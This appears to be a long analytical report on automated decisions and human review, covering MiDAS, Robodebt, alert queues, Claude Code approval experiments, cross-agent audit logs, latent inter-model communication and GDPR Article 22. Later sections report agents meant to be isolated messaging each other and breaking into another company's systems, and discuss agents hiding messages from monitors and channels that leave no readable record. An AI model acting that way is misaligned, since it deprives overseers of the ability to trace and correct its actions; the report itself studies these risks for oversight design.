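Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier and smaller review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the software had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, the state had reviewed 22,427 of them, and 20,965 of those turned out not to be fraudulent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) specified that the figure covered only some of the cases, but later accounts often omit this. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment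 Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, for instance, applies 93% to the whole period. The 85% from the completed review is the better figure for fraud findings made by computer alone.

### The same mistake in Michigan

Michigan's employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed unemployment benefits by the week. Suppose a roofer earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $600 a week. The roofer truthfully reports no wages for the last seven weeks, and the agency's records appear to show seven false statements.

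In May 2017, about halfway through reviewing the cases that had involved its staff, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its reasons for the reversals so far. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of them to averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. In another 15%, the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and nobody had gone back to use it.

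The 72% covers only cases with some human involvement, so the staff had not caught the averaging either. The agency has published no such breakdown for the findings that the computer made alone, though it is reasonable to expect that averaging caused many of those too.

The agency's explanations are also hard to reconcile. If averaging had produced wages that people never earned, there might have been no overpayment. Yet in May the agency attributed only 5% of the reversals to the absence of an overpayment, and in August it described most reversals as honest overpayments. This may be partly because it reversed an averaged case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't. In some reversed cases, therefore, the agency couldn't prove fraud but also hadn't established what the person earned.

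As in Australia, warnings didn't stop the process quickly. Lawyers noticed a surge in appeals, and Charette reports that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings as well. The agency's income from fraud cases grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year, and collecting money from its own mistakes gave it less reason to look for them.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. About 3,000 people sued over the wider harm, including lost homes and bankruptcies, and waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement.

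### How much was due to removing people?

The 41-point difference between the 85% and 44% error rates is not a reliable measure of how much error Michigan's investigators prevented, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with human involvement as also including contact with the claimant. People who answer the agency's letters may differ from people who don't. Investigators may also have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud, in which case fewer findings would have been wrong whatever they did.

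The line between the groups isn't clear either. In January 2017 the agency described the 30,000 or so cases it still had to review as ones that had involved staff. By August it counted only 22,589 such cases, and its computer-only group had nearly 18,000 more cases than the first review had covered. The agency didn't explain the change in its August announcement.

The gap is still large enough to take seriously. Contacting the claimant is part of what staff do, so a difference that comes from contact is partly a real effect of having staff involved. But these figures don't show how many of the 34,200 mistakes an investigator would have caught. Investigators clearly wouldn't have caught all of them, since the cases they did handle had a 44% error rate.

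Robodebt is even harder to blame on automation alone. From July 2015, more than a year before the full online launch, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. People who have to follow an unlawful rule will also produce unlawful debts, though more slowly. In a case study, Clarke blames a combination of poor data-matching, faulty inference and inadequate legal foundations, which seems right.

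According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australian agencies had used averaging for more than 30 years, but only after experienced staff had tried and failed to find out what a person earned in each fortnight. This also sometimes overestimated people's income, but apparently not often, and it drew few complaints, if any. The calculation was the same, so the staff's earlier investigation probably made most of the difference.

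In the 2015 version, everyone who responded still spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to their explanation and help them enter the right figures. The online system removed that conversation, and Glenn thought the department had failed to recognise how much it mattered.

Glenn noticed a second difference that affects the argument about pace. The 100,000 cases that staff handled were generally the riskier ones, so the online system's cases may have included more discrepancies with an innocent explanation. Staff who had time for only 20,000 cases chose the most suspicious, while a system that can process every case also covers the doubtful ones. The share of errors can therefore rise with the pace, even if the method stays the same. In the earlier example, an increase from 10% to 15% would raise the number of wrong actions from 26,000 to 39,000.

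Nobody knows what share of Robodebt's debts were wrong. Critics pointed to the roughly 20% of cases in which the department contacted somebody and then raised no debt. Glenn objected that this wasn't an error rate, since the old manual investigations had cleared about the same proportion. That is fair, but the figure covers only people who managed to reply to the department. It leaves out those who never saw the letter, or who paid because they couldn't find a payslip from 2011.

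A language model might have avoided the central mistake. It could read a payslip, identify that a student had worked only in the summer, or request dates from an employer. But the government could cancel the averaged debts together because they shared the same error. A model's mistakes would have been less consistent, so somebody would have had to reopen the cases one at a time. Michigan's review of nearly 63,000 cases did not finish until two years after the automated findings had stopped.

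### What the cases show about handoffs

In both places the data was good enough for its first use. A tax office needs a yearly total, and a quarterly wage report can be accurate. The data's meaning changed when it passed to a system that needed fortnightly or weekly figures. Australia's compliance officers used to notice this because they had to decide whether a particular person owed money, and they couldn't do that from the tax record. Once the software had a rule for filling in the missing information, nothing in the process showed that it had been missing.

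The new process also moved the job of correcting errors to the people least able to do it. The welfare department could legally require employers to produce records, but it left former casual workers to ask for them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, but this helps only those who know a decision has been made and can show why it is wrong.

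The mistake most likely to carry over to other systems is probably treating silence as confirmation. Robodebt left weeks between the first letter and the debt, but only the recipient could use that time. If the recipient did nothing, the software treated the averaged figure as settled and went ahead. A service desk could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its agent emails Jordan Lee to ask whether the Tor login was genuine, waits ten minutes, and takes the lack of a reply as a sign that a thief has the account. Jordan may be in a meeting, or may be unable to read the email because the agent has already disabled the account.

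## When does review by a person help, and what does it cost?

Review by a person helps when the reviewer has information the software lacks, or can get it in time. It also adds wages and delay. Australia's compliance officers could make an employer explain when someone had earned their money, which the software couldn't work out from a yearly total. But in Michigan, the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators took part in. Having a person in the process therefore doesn't guarantee a good check, and some checkpoints probably do more harm than good.

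### Ten thousand alerts a day

Suppose a large company's security system produces 10,000 alerts a day, and an administrator needs five minutes to read each one and press Block or Ignore. That is about 833 hours of work a day, or 104 eight-hour shifts. Alerts arrive at weekends too, so if administrators work five days a week, the company needs about 146 of them, not counting cover for holidays. An agent that takes ten seconds per alert can handle 8,640 a day, so two agents could do the same work.

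Even a small shortage of reviewers eventually causes long delays, because unreviewed alerts accumulate. With 100 administrators on shift each day, the company can review 9,600 alerts a day, 400 fewer than arrive. After 30 days the backlog is 12,000 and a new alert waits about 30 hours for review. After a year the backlog is 146,000 and the wait is about 15 days.

If λ alerts arrive each day and staff can review only μ of them, with μ smaller than λ, a queue that starts empty holds (λ − μ) × *t* alerts after *t* days. It grows without limit, because a longer queue doesn't make alerts arrive more slowly or people read faster. In practice, the queue gets shorter because the administrators review less. They start skimming, or somebody tells them to skip everything marked "low".

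Even with just enough staff to review every alert, delays build up because alerts come in bursts and an administrator can't save spare minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one. If alerts arrive at random and one administrator reviews them, taking five minutes on average but with wide variation, queueing theory gives an average wait of 5 × ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the share of the administrator's time spent on reviews. The average wait is five minutes when reviews take up half the administrator's time, 45 minutes at 90%, and more than eight hours at 99%. A large team that shares one queue does much better, but it also slows down sharply near full capacity. Keeping waits short therefore requires paying for some staff time that goes unused.

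Waiting for review gives an attacker more time. While the email about Jordan Lee's account sits unread, the thief can copy the salary list or change the bank details that wages go to. Attackers can also lengthen the queue by producing failed logins, which takes almost no effort. A thousand alerts about them would take administrators 83 hours to review. The company can review urgent alerts first, but this helps only if the alerts are prioritized correctly, and a bad field mapping could put the alert about the real theft at the back of the queue.

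### Attack speed and the rush to patch

The best recent evidence on attack speed concerns software flaws. As with a suspicious login, an organisation must decide whether to act at once or let somebody check first. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws to deal with. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. According to VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with AI's help.

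Attackers are speeding up as well. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Much of the increase came from flaws that already had a patch, an update that fixes them. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If so, an organisation that takes a week to approve a patch is exposed to these attacks during that time.

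The average speed of attackers is harder to establish. The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth put the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days in a thread that Menon reposted in November, but she gave no source. A negative average would mean that many attacks start before the flaw is public, and approving patches faster would not prevent those attacks.

On the other hand, attackers never use most flaws. According to VulnCheck figures in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws are known to have been exploited, or about 1.4%. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. When Microsoft released its October update, attackers had exploited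 one of the 1,415 flaws it covered.

The 1.4% is a rough figure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, so the number of records rises even if software is no less safe. VulnCheck's count of 1,363 and Google's of 141 are also clearly based on different definitions of an exploited flaw. Nobody knows in advance which flaws will be exploited. But if the true share is anywhere near 1.4%, installing every patch within hours means taking a lot of risk to fix flaws that nobody was going to exploit.

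The Reuters story in The Straits Times quotes Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated attack testing, as saying that organisations install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without testing them fully. In November 2026, an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence blamed patching that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. He said some systems did not "come back up" afterwards. The agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

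Several large companies had outages in the same fortnight. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its own. It traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. The defect went unnoticed for months, so delay alone doesn't make a change safe. A person or a test also has to look for faults during the delay.

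### A queue that outgrew its reviewers

Project Glasswing built up a queue of findings waiting for human review. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to let security researchers and software companies search for flaws with its most capable models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October the company had reviewed by hand about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

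Fixing the findings was slower still. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after the start of September but marked only 15 more as fixed. By early November, the total was 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Another 4,866 had gone to the maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software, but had no recorded fix.

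VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, criticizes the project harshly. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The true number of fixes is therefore higher than 217, possibly much higher. But Anthropic itself reported the backlog of unreviewed findings.

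Anthropic responded partly by skipping its own check and sending nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. It also launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Both steps moved reviewing work from Anthropic to the maintainers.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault reports that Stenberg analysed 34 of them, with the help of Anthropic's tool and others, and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were real flaws of low severity. One project is not enough to judge how accurate the findings are overall. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of those it has checked are genuine, though VulnCheck questions how the company counts duplicates and withdrawn reports. Stenberg's review was still useful, because if an agent had changed cURL's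 code in response to every report, more than half of those 34 changes would have fixed something that wasn't a security problem.

### Approving by habit

Stenberg is an expert who examined each report. A reviewer who sees the same pop-up for the eightieth time that day may not examine the request. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. A related problem is that pressing Approve becomes a reflex after 79 requests that were fine.

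Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before taking actions such as running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automatic check that uses a model to judge each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

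The company also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to work out the remaining numbers.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only six more than the automatic check stopped alone, and it assumes the testers would have behaved the same way with the check in place. They might well have reviewed commands less carefully, since people who know that software has already screened a request have less reason to read it.

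Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later group may also have included more careless testers, because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. At five minutes per alert, the service desk's administrator would reach the 50th alert after a little over four hours.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so they warrant some caution. The testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own. A developer protecting a real database would probably read more closely. The company's data from real use supports the experiment's findings but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a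 seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and a model did the grading.

Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but notes that the automatic check let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

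Users also bypass checks that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the software not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. An organisation may therefore believe a person is checking each action when that person has turned off the checks.

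People who turn off approval requests can still monitor the agent. In an earlier Anthropic study, which jc-aiwiki summarises, experienced users let the agent approve its own actions in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving individual steps and started watching for signs that the work was going wrong.

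Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole job, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections are surely a matter of taste. But users see plans much less often than permission requests, and the user is the only person who knows what the job was supposed to achieve.

### When people improve on the software

The broadest evidence on combining people with AI comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (2024). They searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured performance on the same task by a person alone, an AI system alone, and both together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results in total.

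The experiments scored performance differently, so their results were compared using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive number here means the combination did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
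| Whichever was better alone, when choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Whichever was better alone, when creating content | +0.19 |
| The person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but whichever was stronger, the person or the AI, would have done better working alone. The gain for creating content could be due to chance, because few experiments tested it. The loss for choosing between options is better supported, and it is more relevant to a checkpoint, where the reviewer chooses between options.

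The last two rows matter most for the service desk. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so adding people gave worse results than using the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the AI.

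In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an administrator would after receiving a recommendation to block. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence level made no significant difference on average, so a company probably can't make weak human review effective by adding the AI's reasons to the email.

Results varied widely around these averages. The experiments also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Models have improved a lot since then, so the software is now likely to outperform the person in more tasks, which makes the −0.54 more relevant. But most of these experiments measured ordinary performance, such as the share of correct answers. A company might accept a slightly lower average if its reviewers stopped the one mistake in a thousand that would shut down payroll. Anthropic's experiment tested something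 like that rare mistake, and the people did badly.

### What a useful reviewer needs

The reviewer needs evidence from outside the ticket, such as a phone call to Jordan Lee. An administrator who only reads the ticket learns nothing new about whether a thief has the password. Reviewers can also add skill, as the people in the bird experiment did, but few administrators can tell a thief from a privacy enthusiast by looking at an internet address.

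Extra evidence helps software in the same way. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's automatic check with simulated attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a store of code was public or private. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of what people contribute at a checkpoint is information that the software has not been given.

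Finding evidence takes time. If the phone call lengthens each review from five minutes to 15, reviewing the 10,000 daily alerts takes about 313 shifts instead of 104. If a company relies on reviewers to make the call but hires only enough of them to click through the alerts, they will click without calling.

The reviewer must also be free to refuse. The Australian staff who applied income averaging by hand could see individual cases but had to follow the rule. An administrator can be similarly constrained without a formal rule, for example if pressing Ignore requires a written explanation and pressing Block doesn't, or if the manager ranks staff by how many tickets they close.

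Finally, the cases must be few enough that the reviewer still expects to find something wrong. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and gets no feedback to make them look harder. A company with thousands of alerts therefore has to choose which ones a person will see, even if it would prefer to have them all reviewed.

### Locking out Jordan Lee, or waiting

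Disabling an account is a hard case because acting at once and waiting for review can both do harm. If the service desk's agent disables Jordan's account immediately and the login was genuine, Jordan can't work. If the agent waits for an administrator and the login was a thief's, the thief can keep using the account in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of these tickets that involve a real thief, and *c* the share of false alarms that the administrator recognises. A needless lockout costs *L*, a thief does damage worth *D* per hour, the review itself costs *R*, and the answer takes *t* hours. If the administrator never lets a real thief through, review is worth it when:

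(1 − *p*) × *c* × *L* > *p* × *D* × *t* + *R*

The left side is the lockouts that review prevents, and the right side is the damage thieves do during the wait plus the cost of the administrator's time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lockout costs £200, a thief does £2,000 of damage an hour, and a review costs £5. How the two sides compare then depends heavily on the alerts and the reviewer.

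| Tickets that involve a thief | False alarms the administrator catches | Longest wait at which review is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 42 minutes |
| 10% | 10% | 3.9 minutes |
| 50% | 80% | 4.5 minutes |

In the first row, where a good administrator has many false alarms to catch, review reduces the company's losses if it takes less than 42 minutes on average, including the wait. An administrator who is busy 80% of the time takes 25 minutes on average. One who is busy 90% of the time takes 50 minutes, so the company would lose less by letting the agent act alone.

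The second row describes the administrator who approves by habit. The limit is shorter than the five minutes a review takes, so this checkpoint loses money even when the queue is empty. The limit in the third row is also too short for a review, but for a better reason. The alerts are accurate enough that the agent should disable the account first and let a person sort out the false alarms afterwards.

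Administrators can also mistakenly ignore a real thief, which is a reason to automate however quickly they respond. If they press Ignore on one thief in 20, and each of those thefts costs £20,000, the limit in the first row falls from 42 minutes to about 12.

The cost of a lockout can also change from day to day. If the agent disables Jordan's account on the morning payroll is due, hundreds of people may be paid late. If that lockout costs £5,000, the limit in the first row rises to about 18 hours, although a thief with access to the payroll could also do more damage that day. An administrator in the same building would know it was payday, but the ticket doesn't include that information.

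## Who can reconstruct and answer for what two systems did?

An investigator can reconstruct what two connected systems did only if both recorded which request each action belonged to, and many systems don't record this. Without that record, nobody may be able to explain why Jordan Lee lost access, even if each system kept a complete log of its own work. Under EU law, the organisation must still answer for how it used Jordan's data. If the effect on Jordan is serious enough, the organisation may also have to explain the decision and have a person review it.

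### Why two complete logs may not explain one decision

Suppose Jordan complains and somebody opens both logs. According to the security system's log, it raised incident 7731 about the user jordan.lee at 9:14 and sent it out. According to the service desk's log, an administrator disabled the account jlee2 at 9:16 while working on ticket 48213. Neither log has a gap, but nothing connects incident 7731 to ticket 48213 or jordan.lee to jlee2. The agent actually disabled the account, using the administrator's login while the administrator was on a train.

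*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists missing links between agents' records as a risk. If agents A and B each write to their own database, no record shows that A's decision became B's input. Companies also often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). That paper proposes a credential (a digital pass that a program presents to another system) naming both the person who granted the authority and the agent that used it.

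Even that isn't enough when an agent has several jobs from the same person. Suppose the administrator's agent is handling both the Tor ticket and a request from human resources to close the accounts of people who have left, and the list of leavers includes Jordan by mistake. The log shows that the agent looked up Jordan's account, read the list and disabled the account. Either job could have led the agent to disable it. The three actions can be assigned to the two jobs in eight ways (2 × 2 × 2), and the log would look the same for all of them.

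Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove the general version. If the records contain no label for the job, different assignments of actions to jobs produce identical records, so no analysis of those records can tell them apart. (Their worked example doesn't show this, because its two ways of dividing six actions are the same, but the proof doesn't depend on the example.) Investigators therefore can't be certain which job an action belonged to, but they can still make a good guess. If they see that the agent opened the Tor ticket one second before disabling the account, the ticket was probably the reason.

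Guessing gets harder when agents retry failed steps or hand parts of a job to other agents. Mishra and Sharad point out that each retry or helper agent may start a new session, so a session number may not link all the steps. A missing delegation label could mean either that nobody delegated the action or that the software failed to record who did. OCSF, the common format for security events, makes delegation information optional.

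They propose that every tool request must pass through a gateway that attaches the job's identifier as the action happens. Both researchers work for Splunk, which sells software for collecting and searching logs, so the conclusion suits their employer. The argument for recording the identifier at the time is still sound, because nobody can reliably add it later.

### From the alert to the disabled account

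*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields that an agent should log when another agent gives it work, including a number for the whole process, the step that led to the current one, both agents' identities, the authority used and the outcome. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, also separates the agent that planned an action from the one that carried it out, and records which rules the software checked. The table applies these ideas to Jordan's case and adds the field mapping, where information is easily lost.

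| Step | What to record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Security system flags the login | Original event, detection rule, confidence | Whether this rule often flags harmless logins |
| Security system sends the incident | New case number, incident number, exact message | What the service desk should have received |
| Field mapping converts it | Version of the mapping, values before and after | That the mapping dropped "Confidence: Low" |
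| Service desk opens a ticket | Same case number, ticket number | That 7731 and 48213 concern the same login |
| Agent chooses an action | Model version, everything the agent read, rules checked | What could have influenced the choice |
| Agent disables the account | Agent's identity, whose authority it used, tool, account, time, result | That the agent disabled jlee2, and for which job |
| Somebody restores access | Name, time, reason | How long Jordan couldn't work |

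Tracing an action across systems depends mostly on the case number, which is useful only if every system copies it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) suggests measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain of responsibility. An organisation could do this without new software by picking 50 accounts that its agent disabled last month and trying to trace each back to the original alert.

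The entry for authority is hard to fill in. In *SARC*, the chain should start with whoever requested the action, but in the fully automatic version of the example no person did. The most useful name is probably that of the person who approved the automation, though many organisations couldn't supply one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. It infers that accountability may be absent in about three-quarters of deployments, which goes too far because some of the other 72% can presumably trace actions in some environments.

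All the logs also have to be kept until somebody needs them. If the security system deletes its records after 30 days and Jordan's complaint takes six weeks to reach the right person, only the service desk's records will remain. Australians who had to find old payslips for Robodebt had a similar problem.

Good records can show which job an action belonged to without showing why the agent did it. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that if a stranger's text in a ticket caused the agent to disable the account, their system would correctly link the action to that ticket but wouldn't detect the manipulation. An investigator would need the text itself, and Microsoft's experiments showed how hard an attack is to trace once an agent has rewritten the request. Mishra and Sharad's design deliberately leaves out the contents of messages, which protects privacy, since tickets can contain medical details or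 passwords, but also excludes the best evidence of an attack. An organisation that keeps the contents needs to restrict who can read them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, warns that working out what happened across a whole system can be a heavy burden for a reviewer, even when each agent's log is legible.

### What a person can read

How much an investigator can learn from a message depends on its form.

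| Form of exchange | What a person can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | The exact values, and whether they follow the schema | What the sender meant by them, and why it chose them |
| Ordinary language | What the sender claimed, and the reasons it gave | Whether those reasons caused the action |
| Models' internal numbers | That a message passed, when, and how large it was | What it meant |

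Fixed fields are the easiest to audit in bulk. A simple program can search a million tickets for cases where the security system reported low confidence and the agent disabled the account anyway. But fields hold only the kinds of information their designers anticipated. If the agent can explain its decision in free text, it might write "I disabled the account because the clerk is on leave and can't have logged in", and an investigator can check that against the holiday calendar.

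*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the reasoning a language model writes out can differ from the strategy it acts on, though the paper still considers such text one of the best tools for monitoring agents. It also warns that monitoring could backfire if agents under pressure from their overseers learn to hide messages in innocent-looking text. It is probably safest for a service desk to use fields for whatever the software must check and also a written explanation for the person who investigates.

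Someone also has to read the messages, even if they are readable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI meant to keep some agents isolated, but that in July 2026 they exchanged messages and broke into another company's systems, and that OpenAI learned about this a week later.

According to The Independent, Facebook researchers stopped the chats between two negotiating bots in 2017 because they wanted bots that could talk to people. The popular story about the bots' unreadable messages, that Facebook shut them down because they had invented a secret language and frightened the researchers, is mostly wrong.

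### When models exchange numbers instead of words

Researchers are now building systems that exchange messages people can't read, mainly to save time. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. To send a message in words, it has to convert these numbers into text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiving model has to convert the text back into numbers. Most of the new methods skip both conversions by passing on the key-value cache, the numbers a model stores about the text it has processed so far.

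Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams of agents in which only the last agent writes text. The others reason in numbers and pass their caches along. Across nine sets of maths, science, common-sense and coding problems, these teams finished 4 to 4.3 times faster than teams that communicated in text, produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens, and were usually at least as accurate.

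Passing numbers between different models is harder because each represents text in its own way. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a converter that translates one model's cache for another. Answers arrived 2.5 times faster on average than when the models exchanged text. With one pair of very small models, the text version took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the first model to write its message, while the converter version took 445.

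*Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids the training by blending the two models' caches. It reports that, for one pair of models, the receiving model produced its first token 12.2 times sooner than with text. This figure isn't comparable with the others because it excludes the time to write the rest of the answer, where the gain was smaller. When the researchers replaced the receiver's cache with the sender's instead of blending the two, all but one pair of models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

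Connecting AI systems through their internal numbers instead of text removes a record that investigators could read. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods of doing this and observes that written messages double as an audit log. Liu calculates that one token can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while the numbers behind it have room for more than 40,000. Nobody knows how much of that capacity the receiver uses, but it leaves a lot of room for content that nobody can read.

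An investigator can't work out the content from the results either. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this by giving the receiving model a message about the right problem, a message about a different problem, or no message. On a set of school maths problems, a message about the wrong problem lowered one small model's accuracy by 6.17 percentage points compared with no message, while the right message lowered it by only 1. The right content therefore made a difference of 5.17 points, but an investigator comparing only the right message with no message would have seen just the 1-point drop. On harder problems, the right message raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points and a message about a different problem raised it by 8.33, so more than half of the benefit did not depend on what the message was about. The two models in these tests were small, and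 larger ones may behave differently.

Anthropic researchers have tried translating a model's internal numbers into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They train one model to describe the numbers in words and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved a lot of the information. But the descriptions also include false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training doesn't make them rarer (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). An investigator in Jordan's case might read that the security system had detected a foreign passport when there was no passport in the data. The method is therefore useful for finding leads, but its descriptions are too unreliable to be a good basis for deciding who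 was at fault.

According to *LCGuard* (2026), safety tools for teams of agents usually check the agents' text or actions, so they don't limit what models send each other as numbers. The action stays visible, because the agent has to use a tool to disable Jordan's account. But an organisation could log every such action and still have no readable record of what led to it.

For now, this is unlikely to affect a security system and a service desk from different companies. Both main protocols, MCP and A2A, carry text. Exchanging caches also requires access to the inner workings of both models, which companies that sell models as a service rarely give. Liu recommends ordinary language wherever organisations need to work together or people need oversight. Numerical messages are more likely to appear inside a single vendor's product, where the customer may not know about them.

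### When a score is already a decision

Legal responsibility, like a case number, can get lost between two organisations. The leading EU judgment on this concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it told her the score and the general method but kept the details secret. It said its customers made the decisions.

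Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA's position was that it only produced a number. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

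1. There must be a decision. The court read this broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The effect must be legal or similarly significant. A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the firm receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The court's main reason was that, if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ would have had a right to information that SCHUFA had no duty to provide. The bank couldn't have provided it either, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

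The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

The court considered how strongly banks relied on the score, not whether an employee signed the refusal. By the same reasoning, a company probably can't avoid Article 22 by having staff review the software's recommendations if they approve nearly all of them.

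### Which duties apply to a service desk

Suppose Jordan works in Dublin, where EU law applies, and an outside company runs the security system. The company sends Jordan's employer a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a thief is to be using an account, and the service desk's agent disables any account that scores above 90. This has the same structure as the SCHUFA case. The employer knows that it disabled the account but not how the security company calculated the score, and the security company can say that it only supplied a number.

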